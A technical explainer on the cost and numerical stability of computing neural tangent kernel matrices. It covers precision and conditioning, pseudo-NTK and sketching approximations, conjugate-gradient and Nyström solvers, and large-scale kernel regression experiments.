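A computer stores each entry with a small relative error, and the resulting error in the small eigenvalues can be larger than the eigenvalues themselves. Ameli and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a calculation loses significant accuracy once the condition number exceeds about 10³ in 16-bit arithmetic, 10⁶ in single precision and 10¹⁵ in double precision. The condition numbers of their matrices are far above the limit for single precision and within about a factor of 1,000 of the limit for double.

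Multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose makes this worse, because it squares the condition number. Suppose two training examples have the gradients (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0). Their kernel matrix is

K = [[1.00000001, 1], [1, 1]].

Single precision rounds 1.00000001 to 1. All four entries of the matrix are then equal, so it has no inverse and the formula can no longer fit different labels to the two examples. The gradients themselves differed enough for single precision to tell them apart. Numerical analysts therefore advise against forming such products of gradients, but Ameli and colleagues had little choice, because storing the Jacobian would have taken at least hundreds of terabytes.

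The same effect can make the standard algorithm, Cholesky factorisation, fail because it requires every eigenvalue to be positive. Ameli and colleagues found that just converting a matrix from double to single precision could turn small eigenvalues negative. They used a related factorisation that allows negative eigenvalues and takes about the same number of operations.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) estimates the dataset size at which rounding takes over. For m examples, the i-th eigenvalue is roughly m·C·i^(−α) for some constant C, so the smallest is about C·m^(1−α). Random rounding errors of typical size σ in the entries can shift the eigenvalues by about σ√(2m). The two are equal at

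m* = (C/(√2·σ))^(2/(2α−1)).

If α is below ½, the smallest eigenvalue outgrows the rounding error and there is no such limit. For infinite-width kernels of convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image, the predicted limit was about 10⁴ examples in single precision and about 10¹⁰ in double precision. In single precision, errors did appear at about the predicted size. A value of α near 2 would explain the gap between the two limits. Double precision is about 5 × 10⁸ times finer than single, and raising that ratio to the power 2/3 gives a factor of about 660,000.

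Double precision is slow, especially on GPUs. Ameli and colleagues estimate that building the CIFAR-10 matrix for ResNet-50 takes 37 hours in 16-bit arithmetic, 177 in single precision and 297 in double. For the deeper ResNet-101, double precision takes 1,178 hours. Ordinary training can usually avoid this slowdown because neural networks train well in lower precision. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), for example, the networks ran in single precision and the kernels in double. The study averaged most of its results over four random initializations, but its two largest empirical-kernel runs required too much computation to repeat.

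A ridge term also reduces the condition number, because it adds λ to every eigenvalue. If λ is a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, the condition number cannot exceed about a million. But choosing λ for numerical stability can change the answer, as it did in the two-example dataset.

### What the determinant study found

Ameli and colleagues wanted to compute the matrix's log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which some methods use to choose between models. The log-determinant is very sensitive to numerical error, because an error of a factor of 1,000 in an eigenvalue changes the sum by the same amount whether that eigenvalue is large or tiny.

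The table compares several methods on samples small enough for double-precision computation. It gives the log-determinant divided by the number of images, averaged over five trained networks, for two small image classifiers.

| Method | ResNet9, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | MobileNet, 2,500 MNIST images |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, double precision | −4.48 | −81.0 |
| Direct, single precision | 0.43 | −69.4 |
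| Direct, 16-bit | 7.89 | −26.7 |
| Random estimate from matrix–vector products | 13.9 | −12.5 |
| Extrapolation from 500 images | −3.50 | −62.3 |

For ResNet9, single precision gives a value 4.91 too high. Each image contributes ten eigenvalues, so their geometric mean is too large by a factor of about 1.6. Rounding barely affects the large eigenvalues, so it must have inflated some of the smallest ones by a much larger factor.

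The extrapolation relies on the determinant changing in a regular way as the dataset grows. With one output, adding an example multiplies the determinant by the part of the example's kernel value with itself that the earlier examples do not account for. In the dataset of two examples whose kernel value with each other is 0.9, the second example multiplies the determinant by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This factor is the reciprocal of 5.263, the Gᵢᵢ in the formula for removing an example. New examples tend to resemble earlier ones more closely as the dataset grows, and Ameli and colleagues found that the factor shrinks roughly as a power of the number of examples. They fit that curve on a small sample and extend it to the full dataset.

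For the full ResNet-50 matrix, a fit to 5,000 images came within 0.02% of the direct calculation, in 1.5 hours instead of 8.8 days. The random estimate was off by 55%. However, the direct calculation used single precision because double precision was not feasible at this size. The smaller tests suggest that its rounding error could be much larger than 0.02%, so the fit may be further than that from the true value.

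The shortcut also gives only the determinant. A prediction needs the solution α, which has 500,000 entries and depends on the labels. Obtaining α from the full factorisation takes little extra computation, but in single precision the part of α that depends on the smallest eigenvalues would be unreliable.

### Why pooling makes infinite-width kernels expensive

The infinite-width kernel needs a much smaller matrix. All outputs share the same kernel and do not interact, so the matrix has N rows instead of N × O. For CIFAR-10, the matrix has 50,000 rows and takes 20 gigabytes to store, and solving the system takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations. But there are no finite gradient vectors to multiply, so each entry must be calculated through all the layers of the network, which is very slow for some architectures.

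In a convolutional network, that calculation tracks the covariance between the activations at a position in one image and those at a position in the other. If the final layer has separate random weights for each position, only matching positions contribute to the kernel, so images with d pixels need d covariances per layer. Many networks instead use pooling, which averages the features over all positions before the final layer. The covariance between two averages depends on every pair of positions, so each layer needs d² covariances. For 32 × 32 images, pooling raises the number of covariances per layer from 1,024 to about a million for every pair of images in the dataset.

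Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* that computing the whole CIFAR-10 matrix takes about 300 GPU hours for the Myrtle kernel, which comes from a convolutional network with pooling. A standard kernel based only on the distance between two images takes less than a minute, but the Myrtle kernel reduces the test error from about 40% to 10%. Even in runs with up to five million examples, which used an iterative solver, calculating the matrix entries took more compute than solving the system.

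The computation for each pair of images grows with the square of the number of pixels. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, so each pair takes 49² = 2,401 times as much computation. ImageNet also has more pairs, so computing its Myrtle kernel would take tens of thousands of years of GPU time. Adlam and colleagues instead used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and reached 44.7% accuracy.

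Pooling also worsens the conditioning of the matrix. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* cites an earlier result that pooling multiplies the condition number at initialization by the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Training the linearised model with gradient descent avoids the matrix, but the same small eigenvalues make learning slow. After more than 10 million steps, a linearised network with pooling had not reached 90% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was about 70%, lower than both the infinite-width kernel's and the ordinary network's.

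## How can the kernel matrix be computed more cheaply?

Building the kernel matrix takes about N²O²P operations when we multiply the Jacobians directly. We can reduce this by organising the same calculation better, keeping fewer outputs, shortening the gradients or using fewer examples. The first method gives the same matrix, while the other three approximate it and so introduce error beyond that of the linearised model.

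### Exact methods for finite networks

Novak and colleagues call the direct method Jacobian contraction and propose two faster ones. The first, NTK-vector products, multiplies the kernel by vectors instead of multiplying gradients together. For a network with O outputs, the O × O block of the kernel for inputs x and x′ is J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, where J(x) is the Jacobian for x alone. To multiply the block by a vector v, we first run a backward pass at x′ to get J(x′)ᵀv, which is a direction in which to move the parameters. A forward derivative pass at x then computes how fast the outputs on x change as the parameters move in that direction. Each pass takes about as much compute as running the network. Repeating the two passes for each of the O outputs gives the whole block.

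The second method, structured derivatives, uses the form of each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix. The gradient of the network's output with respect to those weights is then a table of products bᵢhⱼ, where b holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's results. The inner product of two such tables simplifies to

(b · b′)(h · h′).

For example, if b = (1, 2), h = (3, 1), b′ = (2, 0) and h′ = (1, 4), the two tables are [[3, 1], [6, 2]] and [[2, 8], [0, 0]], and their inner product is 6 + 8 = 14. The short formula, (b · b′)(h · h′), also gives 2 × 7 = 14. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the formula replaces a million multiplications with about 2,000, without forming the weight gradients.

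The table gives the amount of computation required, up to constant factors. C is the computation needed to run the network on one input, and S is the computation needed to calculate and combine the layers' derivatives. The fully connected network has L hidden layers of W units each.

| Method | Operations, any network | Operations, fully connected | Memory, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | NO·C + N²O²P | N²O²LW² + N²O³W | N²O² + NOW² + NO²W + NLW + LW² |
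| NTK-vector products | N²O·C | N²OLW² + N²O²W | same as above |
| Structured derivatives | NO·C + S | NOLW² + N²O²LW + N²O³ | N²O² + NOW + NLW + LW² |

For a network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, the leading terms are 10⁹ operations per pair of examples for Jacobian contraction, 10⁸ for NTK-vector products and 10⁶ for structured derivatives. All three methods still have to store the matrix's N²O² entries, where N is the number of examples (here 50,000) and O is the number of outputs.

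Structured derivatives reduce the work per entry from P multiplications to about LW, so solving the system becomes the bottleneck at a smaller matrix size. For the network in this example, which has about 10 million parameters, solving would take longer than building the matrix only above 30 million rows with Jacobian contraction. Structured derivatives lower that threshold to about 3LW, or 30,000 rows. The full CIFAR-10 matrix has 500,000 rows, so solving would take most of the time for this network.

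For fully connected networks, NTK-vector products are most efficient when there is only one example or when the outputs outnumber the units in a layer, and structured derivatives are most efficient in most other cases. NTK-vector products lose much of their advantage in convolutional networks, where each weight acts at every position in the image, so running the network takes a lot of computation relative to its number of parameters. In Novak and colleagues' tests on ImageNet classifiers, NTK-vector products were usually slower than Jacobian contraction for one output but faster for all 1,000. Often only structured derivatives could compute the full 1,000 × 1,000 block for a pair of images without running out of memory.

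### The pseudo-NTK

Mohamadi and colleagues replace each O × O block of the kernel with a single number, the pseudo-NTK. They add up the network's outputs, divide by √O and compute the ordinary kernel of the result:

K̂(x, x′) = ∇s(x) · ∇s(x′), where s(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f_O(x))/√O.

This equals the sum of the block's entries divided by O. The approximation uses K̂ as the kernel for every output and sets the kernel between different outputs to zero.

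The argument for this relies on the last layer's random weights. Before training, each output is a different random combination of the same internal features. The kernel between two different outputs involves products of independent weights with mean zero, so it averages to zero. The average kernel of an output with itself is the same for every output. In a wide network, the individual values lie close to these averages. The scaled sum of the outputs is also a random combination of the features with the same distribution, so its kernel has the same average as a single output's kernel with itself. For fully connected ReLU networks of width n, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the relative error in each block is of order 1/√n at initialization, with high probability. They prove similar bounds for the block's largest eigenvalue and for the predictions.

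The approximation discards the interactions between outputs. Suppose a network with two outputs has the block

[[3.0, 0.4], [0.4, 2.6]].

The pseudo-NTK is (3.0 + 2.6 + 0.8)/2 = 3.2, so the approximate block is [[3.2, 0], [0, 3.2]]. The relative error is 21%, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. The approximation is worse for the block [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], where every change in one output comes with an equal and opposite change in the other, so their sum never changes and the pseudo-NTK is zero. The proof rules out such blocks in wide networks at initialization, but not after training.

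The matrix shrinks from NO rows to N, so it needs O² times less memory. One factorisation works for all the outputs, so the solve takes up to O³ times fewer operations. The matrix falls from about 2 terabytes to 20 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, and from 14 exabytes to 14 terabytes for ImageNet, which is still large. The result is like training O separate classifiers, each distinguishing one class from the rest.

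Mohamadi and colleagues compared the pseudo-NTK with the full kernel for four kinds of image classifier, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. At initialization, the two kernels were more similar in wider networks. During training, their entries and largest eigenvalues diverged, but their predictions on 500 other images converged and were nearly identical after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The pseudo-NTK's predictions were also almost always more accurate than the full kernel's. Mohamadi and colleagues cannot explain the convergence or the higher accuracy, though they suggest that ignoring interactions between classes may act as a form of regularisation. The higher accuracy does not make the pseudo-NTK a better approximation to the linearised model, since an exact approximation would be only as accurate as the full kernel.

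They also tried the pseudo-NTK for active learning, which chooses the most useful examples to label. The method started with 100 labelled MNIST digits, added 20 at a time, and used the kernel to predict how much each candidate would change the model's outputs. The pseudo-NTK gave the same accuracy as the full kernel and took about 15% as long. Researchers still use it on trained networks, although no proof covers them. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, a 2026 paper on dividing credit for a model's performance among its training examples, refers to experiments in which the pseudo-NTK remained effective at pretrained weights.

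The conjugate kernel takes even less computation because it includes only the last layer's contribution to the NTK. For a network with one output, it is 1 + z · z′, where z and z′ are the last hidden layer's activations for the two inputs, so computing it requires running the network only once per input. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* that it was only marginally worse than the NTK at fitting smooth functions and at classification, and sometimes better. But it describes a model in which only the last layer trains, so it cannot show how training the other layers would change the outputs.

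### Why random projection preserves the kernel

Random projection also reduces the computation by shortening each gradient from P numbers to k. Each of the k numbers is the gradient's inner product with a random vector, divided by √k. All examples share the same k random vectors.

The inner product of u = (3, 1) and v = (2, −1) is 5. It can be estimated by taking the inner product of each with the same random vector, whose entries are 1 or −1, and multiplying the two results. The vector (1, 1) gives 4 for u and 1 for v, with a product of 4. The vector (1, −1) gives 2 and 3, with a product of 6. The other two sign vectors give the same products, so the average over all four is exactly 5. With longer vectors, each product is still u · v plus cross terms that are positive as often as negative. Averaging the products from k random vectors makes the error from these terms shrink as 1/√k.

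For two high-dimensional gradients of length 1 at right angles, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. It rises to about 0.022 if they are nearly parallel. The error hardly depends on the original number of parameters. It is small compared with a kernel value of 0.9 but larger than a value of 0.01.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a whole dataset. In the version Mahowald and colleagues use, some linear map to k dimensions preserves all the squared distances between n vectors to within a fraction ε if k > 8 ln(n)/ε². Inner products then follow approximately from the identity u · v = ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²). For 50,000 gradients, this bound gives a k of about 8,700 for an error of 10% and about 870,000 for an error of 1%, compared with the 25 million parameters of ResNet-50.

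Projection still requires a backward pass for every gradient, and multiplying each gradient by a dense random matrix takes kP multiplications. For 50,000 gradients, these multiplications are about a third of the work of building the exact one-output matrix. Fast random transforms avoid most of this work, because the number of operations they need grows only slightly faster than P. The data-attribution method TRAK also uses projected gradients.

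A projected kernel matrix also has rank at most k. With 50,000 examples and k = 8,700, it has no inverse, so the prediction needs a ridge term or a pseudo-inverse. Mahowald and colleagues show that projection changes the prediction by at most an amount proportional to εμ₁/λ², where μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and λ is the ridge term. Making the ridge term ten times smaller therefore makes this bound 100 times weaker, though they describe the bound as very conservative.

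Random vectors can also be used to estimate properties of the matrix without computing any of its entries. If s contains a random sign for each row, the average of sᵀKs is the trace of K, the sum of its diagonal entries. Since sᵀKs = ‖Jᵀs‖², a backward pass gives one estimate. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes software that estimates traces from derivative passes. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses 10 random vectors per training step to study language models, whose kernel matrices can have 10⁸ rows or more.

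*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) compares random sketches whose average is the full kernel with a method that estimates only the trace. The trace method can recover the diagonal entries but not the off-diagonal ones, so it is not enough for a prediction, which depends on both.

### Sketching infinite-width kernels

The infinite-width kernel has no finite-length gradient vectors to project, so in *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features*, Zandieh, Han and colleagues (2021) build a short list of features for each input directly from the kernel's formula. The inner product of two inputs' lists approximates their kernel value, so ordinary linear regression on the features avoids computing the N × N matrix.

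For fully connected ReLU networks, the kernel formula combines two functions of the angle φ between the inputs, layer by layer. One of them, 1 − φ/π, is the probability that a random vector has inner products of the same sign with both inputs, so we can estimate it by sampling random vectors. Zandieh and colleagues call features obtained this way random features.

The other method approximates the two functions with polynomials. A power of an inner product is an inner product of longer vectors. For example, (x · y)² is the inner product of the vector of all products xᵢxⱼ with the vector of all products yᵢyⱼ. If x and y have d entries each, the vectors for the p-th power have dᵖ entries. The PolySketch technique computes random projections of these vectors without constructing them. The random-feature method also uses PolySketch, to stop its feature vectors from growing exponentially with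 depth.

For convolutional networks with pooling, the cost of the sketch grows only linearly with the number of pixels in each image, not with its square as in the exact calculation. Zandieh and colleagues tested the sketch on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network:

| Method | Features per image | Test accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 4,096 | 67.58% | 780 |
| Sketch | 8,192 | 70.46% | 1,870 |
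| Sketch | 16,384 | 72.06% | 5,160 |
| Gradients of a random finite network | 42,816 | 65.21% | 580 |
| Exact infinite-width kernel | none | 70.47% | over 1,000,000 |

The largest sketch was more than 150 times faster than the exact kernel and more accurate. Zandieh and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to a regularising effect of the approximation. The exact kernel's accuracy comes from an earlier study, so small differences may be due to the experimental set-up. The table does not show how often the two methods gave the same prediction for an individual image.

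The approximation did worse on CT, a regression dataset with 53,500 examples. The exact kernel had a mean squared error of 30.5 and took 72 seconds. Random features took 2 seconds, but their error was about 50% higher, at 46.9.

The theory is of limited use in choosing the number of features. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the sketch can approximate any kernel value to within a fraction ε, with high probability. But their bound on the running time contains the factor L¹¹/ε^6.7, which is about 9 × 10¹¹ for three layers and an error of 10%. The experiments used far less computation, so the evidence for the sketch's accuracy in them is empirical.

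Approximating each entry accurately also does not guarantee an accurate solution when the matrix is ill-conditioned. Zandieh and colleagues therefore prove a stronger guarantee for the whole matrix plus a ridge term, but only for two-layer networks. Their methods work for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but do not directly apply to transformers, the architecture most language models use.

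### The distilled NTK

Mahowald and colleagues reduce the number of examples as well as the length of the gradients. They start from a trained network and adjust a small set of synthetic images until the network's features on them match averages of its features on real images. They then compute the gradients on the synthetic images and shorten these gradients by random projection. They combine the projected gradients into an even smaller set and use it for kernel ridge regression. Each class has its own kernel, so this method also leaves out the interactions between outputs.

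A few examples can stand in for many if the other examples' gradients are close to weighted sums of theirs. The synthetic images then play the same role as the selected columns in a Nyström approximation. To make the final set, Mahowald and colleagues sum gradients, using eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as weights. Some of these sums represent clusters of similar examples, and others represent patterns that cross between clusters. In one class, the clusters alone did not capture about 14% of the variation.

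The main test used a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Replacing the real images with synthetic ones cut the number of Jacobian calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. Using all three stages together cut time and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000.

Accuracy rose quickly towards that of the original network as the number of gradients increased. With five combined gradients instead of the original 500, the kernel model classified 76% of test images correctly and agreed with the network on 78%. Selecting five of the original gradients gave clearly worse results. Performance differed by about 10% when the kernel came from a network trained only on the synthetic images.

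The compression works because a few eigenvalues account for most of the kernel matrix. On the 500 synthetic images, the largest 31 to 41 eigenvalues in each class made up 95% of the total. But the remaining 5% can matter a lot for some labels. In the earlier dataset of two examples, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the shared pattern makes up 95% of the total. Keeping only that pattern would change the prediction for labels (1, −1) from 1.0 to 0. High accuracy on ImageNette suggests that its class labels depend mostly on the large eigenvalues, but questions about unusual or mislabelled examples may depend on the small ones.

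The distilled NTK also has a narrower scope than the original formula, because it compactly describes an already trained network and does not simulate training from the start. Mahowald and colleagues evaluate the gradients at the trained network's parameters and fit the kernel model to that network's outputs. They do not test whether the kernel at the initial parameters compresses as well. They describe their method as practical for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples, so its performance on the whole of ImageNet remains untested.

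## Can the prediction be obtained without inverting the matrix?

The closed-form prediction requires the weights α that solve Kα = y − f₀. Iterative methods can find these weights without factorising K and, for the empirical kernel, without building K at all. To keep the formulas short, we take the initial outputs f₀ to be zero and include any ridge term in K.

### Conjugate gradients

Solving Kα = y is the same as minimizing the bowl-shaped function ½αᵀKα − yᵀα, because its gradient is Kα − y. Gradient descent can find the minimum using only products of K with vectors, but it is slow when the bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. The conjugate gradient method, which Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952, uses the same products but chooses better directions to step in. Shewchuk (1994), in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing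 Pain*, calls it the most prominent iterative method for sparse systems, whose matrices consist mostly of zeros. Kernel matrices usually have few zeros, so each product takes more computation, but the method works the same way.

The algorithm keeps track of the weights α, the residual r = y − Kα and a search direction d. It starts with α = 0 and r = d = y, then repeats four steps:

1. Compute Kd.
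2. Add a·d to α, where a = (r · r)/(d · Kd). This moves α to the lowest point of the bowl along d.
3. Subtract a·Kd from r.
4. Replace d with r + b·d, where b is the new value of r · r divided by the old one.

The fourth step makes the new direction "conjugate" to the earlier ones, meaning that its inner product with K times any earlier direction is zero. Moving along it therefore does not undo earlier progress.

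For the dataset of two examples with K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and labels (1, 0), the first direction is (1, 0), which gives a = 1, α = (1, 0) and r = (0, −0.9). The next direction is (0, −0.9) + 0.81 × (1, 0) = (0.81, −0.9), with a = 5.263. After this second step, the weights are (5.263, −4.737), which is the exact solution. Gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate removes 10% of the error at each step, so it needs 44 steps to make the error 100 times smaller.

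### Why the condition number matters

After s steps, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is its starting value times q(μ), where q is a polynomial of degree s with q(0) = 1. Conjugate gradients finds the polynomial that makes the total error smallest. With two eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree two can be zero at both, which is why the example took two steps. With many eigenvalues spread over a wide range, the method needs many steps, because only a polynomial of high degree can drop from 1 at μ = 0 to almost 0 before the smallest eigenvalue and stay near 0 up to the largest.

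Balabanov, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Preconditioning via Randomized Range Deflation (RandRAND)*, give the usual guarantee that the error of conjugate gradients falls by a factor of at least e², or about 7.4, every √κ steps, where κ is the matrix's condition number. Gradient descent needs about κ steps for the same reduction. If κ is a million, making the error a million times smaller takes up to 6,900 steps with conjugate gradients, compared with 6.9 million with gradient descent.

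Each step of conjugate gradients multiplies the stored matrix by a vector, which takes about 2m² operations for a matrix of m rows. Cholesky factorisation takes m³/3, so conjugate gradients takes fewer operations for one set of labels if it needs fewer than m/6 steps. For the full CIFAR-10 matrix of 500,000 rows, that is about 83,000 steps. A condition number of 10¹², like those Ameli and colleagues measured, could require millions. In exact arithmetic the method would finish within m steps, but rounding errors make the search directions gradually lose their conjugacy, so this limit is no longer guaranteed.

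In practice one stops iterating when the residual is small. Adlam and colleagues argue that further steps are then unlikely to change the predictions much. This is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy, but the individual weights in α can still be wrong. The error in α along an eigenvector is the residual along that eigenvector divided by its eigenvalue, so a residual of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.1 if the eigenvalue is 0.1, and 10,000 if it is 10⁻⁶. The formula for removing a training example uses these weights directly, so it needs a more accurate solution.

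### What a preconditioner does

A preconditioner is a matrix M that approximates K⁻¹ and takes little compute to apply. The solver works on MKα = My, which has the same solution as the original system and a much lower condition number if M is well chosen. If M were exactly K⁻¹, the solver would finish in one step, but computing it would require the inversion that the solver is meant to avoid.

A common compromise is to correct only the largest eigenvalues. Suppose a matrix has 100 eigenvalues between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and the rest lie between 1 and 100. A preconditioner that reduces the large eigenvalues to about 100 cuts the condition number κ from a million to about 100, and √κ from 1,000 to about 10.

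Balabanov and colleagues tested such a method on a regression problem with 10,000 random features and a condition number of about 4 × 10¹³. Their preconditioner used 500 random directions to find and shrink the largest eigenvalues. An algorithm closely related to conjugate gradients then reached machine precision in fewer than 20 steps, whereas it barely converged without the preconditioner. In a second test, where the eigenvalues fell more slowly, the condition number dropped only to about 10⁴. Both tests approximated a Gaussian kernel, so they don't show how well the preconditioner would work on an NTK.

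### Nyström and block-diagonal approximations

A preconditioner changes the number of steps but not the solution. The alternative is to replace K with a simpler matrix, which gives a different solution.

The Nyström approximation computes the kernel values of all N training examples with only c of them:

K ≈ K_Nc K_cc⁻¹ K_cN.

Here K_Nc holds the columns of K for the chosen examples, K_cN is its transpose, and K_cc holds the kernel values among the chosen examples. If we choose only the first example in the two-example dataset, the approximation is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.81]]. Only the last entry is wrong; it should be 1. The missing 0.19 is the part of the second example that the first does not account for.

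A related method, the subset of regressors, predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values for the chosen examples but fits the weights to all the labels. A block-diagonal approximation divides the examples into groups and sets every kernel value between groups to zero. The table shows the predictions for the usual test input, whose kernel values with the two examples are 0.95 and 0.85.

| Method | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (1, −1) |
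|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Subset of regressors, first example chosen | 0.997 | 0.052 |
| Block-diagonal, one example per block | 1.800 | 0.100 |

Both approximations lose most of the difference between the examples, which is the pattern with the small eigenvalue. The block-diagonal method also counts the shared pattern almost twice, because it fits each block to the labels without accounting for the other. This may matter less for classification, which depends only on the order of the outputs.

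The standard Nyström method uses the approximate matrix to find α but keeps the exact kernel values for the test input, and this combination can make the method unstable. The approximate matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, so it needs a small ridge term. With a ridge of 10⁻⁶, the prediction for labels (1, −1) is about 5,200. This happens because the approximate matrix implies a second kernel value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for the test input, which differs from the exact value by 0.005, and the formula divides that difference by the ridge. This may explain why Adlam and colleagues got poor results from the Nyström method until they tuned the ridge, which was 10⁻⁶ in their other experiments.

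For 1.6 million examples, a Nyström approximation that uses 50,000 chosen examples needs about a sixteenth as many kernel values as the full symmetric matrix does. Splitting the 1.6 million examples into 32 blocks of 50,000 needs about a thirty-second as many, and solving the blocks separately takes 1/32², or 1/1,024, as many operations as factorising the full matrix.

### Kernel regression on five million examples

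In 2023, Adlam and colleagues tested how far the exact approach could scale with infinite-width kernels. They took most of their data from CIFAR-5m, a set of images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10.

They divided the upper half of the kernel matrix into blocks of 5,000 × 5,000 entries, computed the blocks independently on many GPUs and saved them to disk. The largest matrix, for five million examples, took up about 100 terabytes in double precision. One computer then ran conjugate gradients while many others multiplied their parts of the matrix by the current search direction. Each machine's part covered only some of the rows and columns, so it needed only part of the vector, which greatly reduced communication time. The preconditioner, a partial Cholesky factorisation, was critical for convergence.

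Other large-scale solvers save memory by recomputing the kernel values at every step. Adlam and colleagues could not do this, because computing the values even once took more compute than the whole solve. Their five-million-example run used a convolutional kernel without pooling. The Myrtle kernel, which requires more compute, was used on at most 1.6 million examples. At the reported rate of 300 GPU hours for 50,000 images, computing the Myrtle matrix for 1.6 million would have taken about 300,000 GPU hours.

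Adlam and colleagues also used the 1.6 million examples to compare conjugate gradients on the full matrix with four approximations: Nyström, subset of regressors, block-diagonal, and the Bayesian committee machine, which fits a separate model to each block and combines their predictions. All four improved as the number of chosen examples or the block size grew, and the first two did best. But even with 50,000 chosen examples or blocks of that size, near the largest system an ordinary CPU could solve directly, all four had clearly higher error than conjugate gradients. They chose the examples at random, so a better selection might have narrowed the gap.

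This result conflicts with a common rule for choosing the number of Nyström examples. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) cites a recommendation to use about √N examples and log N steps of conjugate gradients, which reduces the time to about N√N log N and the memory to about N. For 1.6 million images, √N is about 1,265. Adlam and colleagues used up to 40 times as many examples and still lost accuracy, so √N examples seem to be too few for this kernel.

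For the original CIFAR-10 task, they expanded the training set to a million images by cropping, flipping and otherwise altering the existing ones. The table compares their kernels with the best results they cite for finite networks of the same general type, which were also trained on altered images.

| Architecture | Kernel accuracy | Finite network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
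| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Myrtle, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The 91.2% accuracy was a record for a pure kernel method. An earlier Myrtle kernel had reached 89.8% with 100,000 images, so a matrix with 100 times as many entries and a better-tuned architecture together added 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, the Myrtle kernel scored 79.4% and the finite network 89.8%, a larger gap than on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the finite network came from another study and the tuned kernel used a modified architecture. Still, solving the system exactly on far more data did not close the gap.

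The kernels' squared error on CIFAR-5m kept falling as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent of 0.09 for the fully connected kernel, 0.10 for the convolutional one and 0.13 for Myrtle. At an exponent of 0.13, ten times as much data reduces the error by 26%. Halving the error would take about 200 times as much data and a matrix with about 40,000 times as many entries.

The kernels compared better with other methods on tasks outside image recognition. On a dataset of mutated virus proteins, they beat the best published result on three of six tests. For predicting the biological activity of small molecules, a graph-network kernel trained on 350,000 examples had an average precision of 0.265. Two simple finite graph networks had 0.202 and 0.227, and the best published method had 0.301. Adlam and colleagues tuned these kernels on at most 2,500 training examples because every change of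 architecture meant computing a new matrix.

### Solvers since then

Solvers have since improved. In October 2026, Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, combined a Nyström approximation, conjugate gradients and a block-diagonal preconditioner. Their solver restricts the prediction to c chosen examples but fits it to all N labels, using the system

(K_cN K_Nc + λN K_cc)α = K_cN y.

Falkon, an earlier solver for the same system, uses a preconditioner with c² entries, where c is the number of chosen examples, and in tests it ran out of memory above 100,000 of them. BLOKS divides the chosen examples into blocks and builds a small preconditioner for each, so the memory depends on the block size and not on c. These preconditioners ignore interactions between blocks, but the system being solved includes them, so with enough steps BLOKS converges to the same answer as Falkon. In practice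 BLOKS runs for a fixed number of steps, so larger blocks gave somewhat lower test errors.

On HIGGS, a physics dataset with about 9 million training examples, Vitale and colleagues increased c from 200,000 to 3.2 million on a single GPU. The time rose from 0.9 to 14.7 hours, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones, rose from 0.8232 to 0.8277. BLOKS also took 5 hours to train on a dataset of over 900 million taxi rides.

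These experiments used Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels, not an NTK. These kernels are simple formulas based on the distance between two inputs. On CIFAR-5m, BLOKS reached 88.0% accuracy and Falkon 87.7%, both using features from a pretrained network as inputs.

BLOKS relies on kernel values being quick to compute. The rectangular matrix for the largest HIGGS run would take more than 100 terabytes to store, so the solver recomputes its entries as it goes. With the Myrtle kernel, a single step would require the values between 4.8 million images and 100,000 chosen ones, which would take about 13 years to compute on one GPU. For slow infinite-width kernels, most of the computing time goes into the kernel values, and better solvers don't reduce that time.

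### The same prediction from a smaller matrix

The empirical kernel matrix is the product of the Jacobian J and its transpose, which gives two ways to avoid using it. In this part we write the ridge term separately, so K = JJᵀ.

The first way is the system with one row per parameter, which we gave earlier without deriving it. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI) = (JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ,

since both sides equal JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ. With λ above zero, both matrices in brackets have inverses. Multiplying by one inverse on the left and the other on the right gives

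(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

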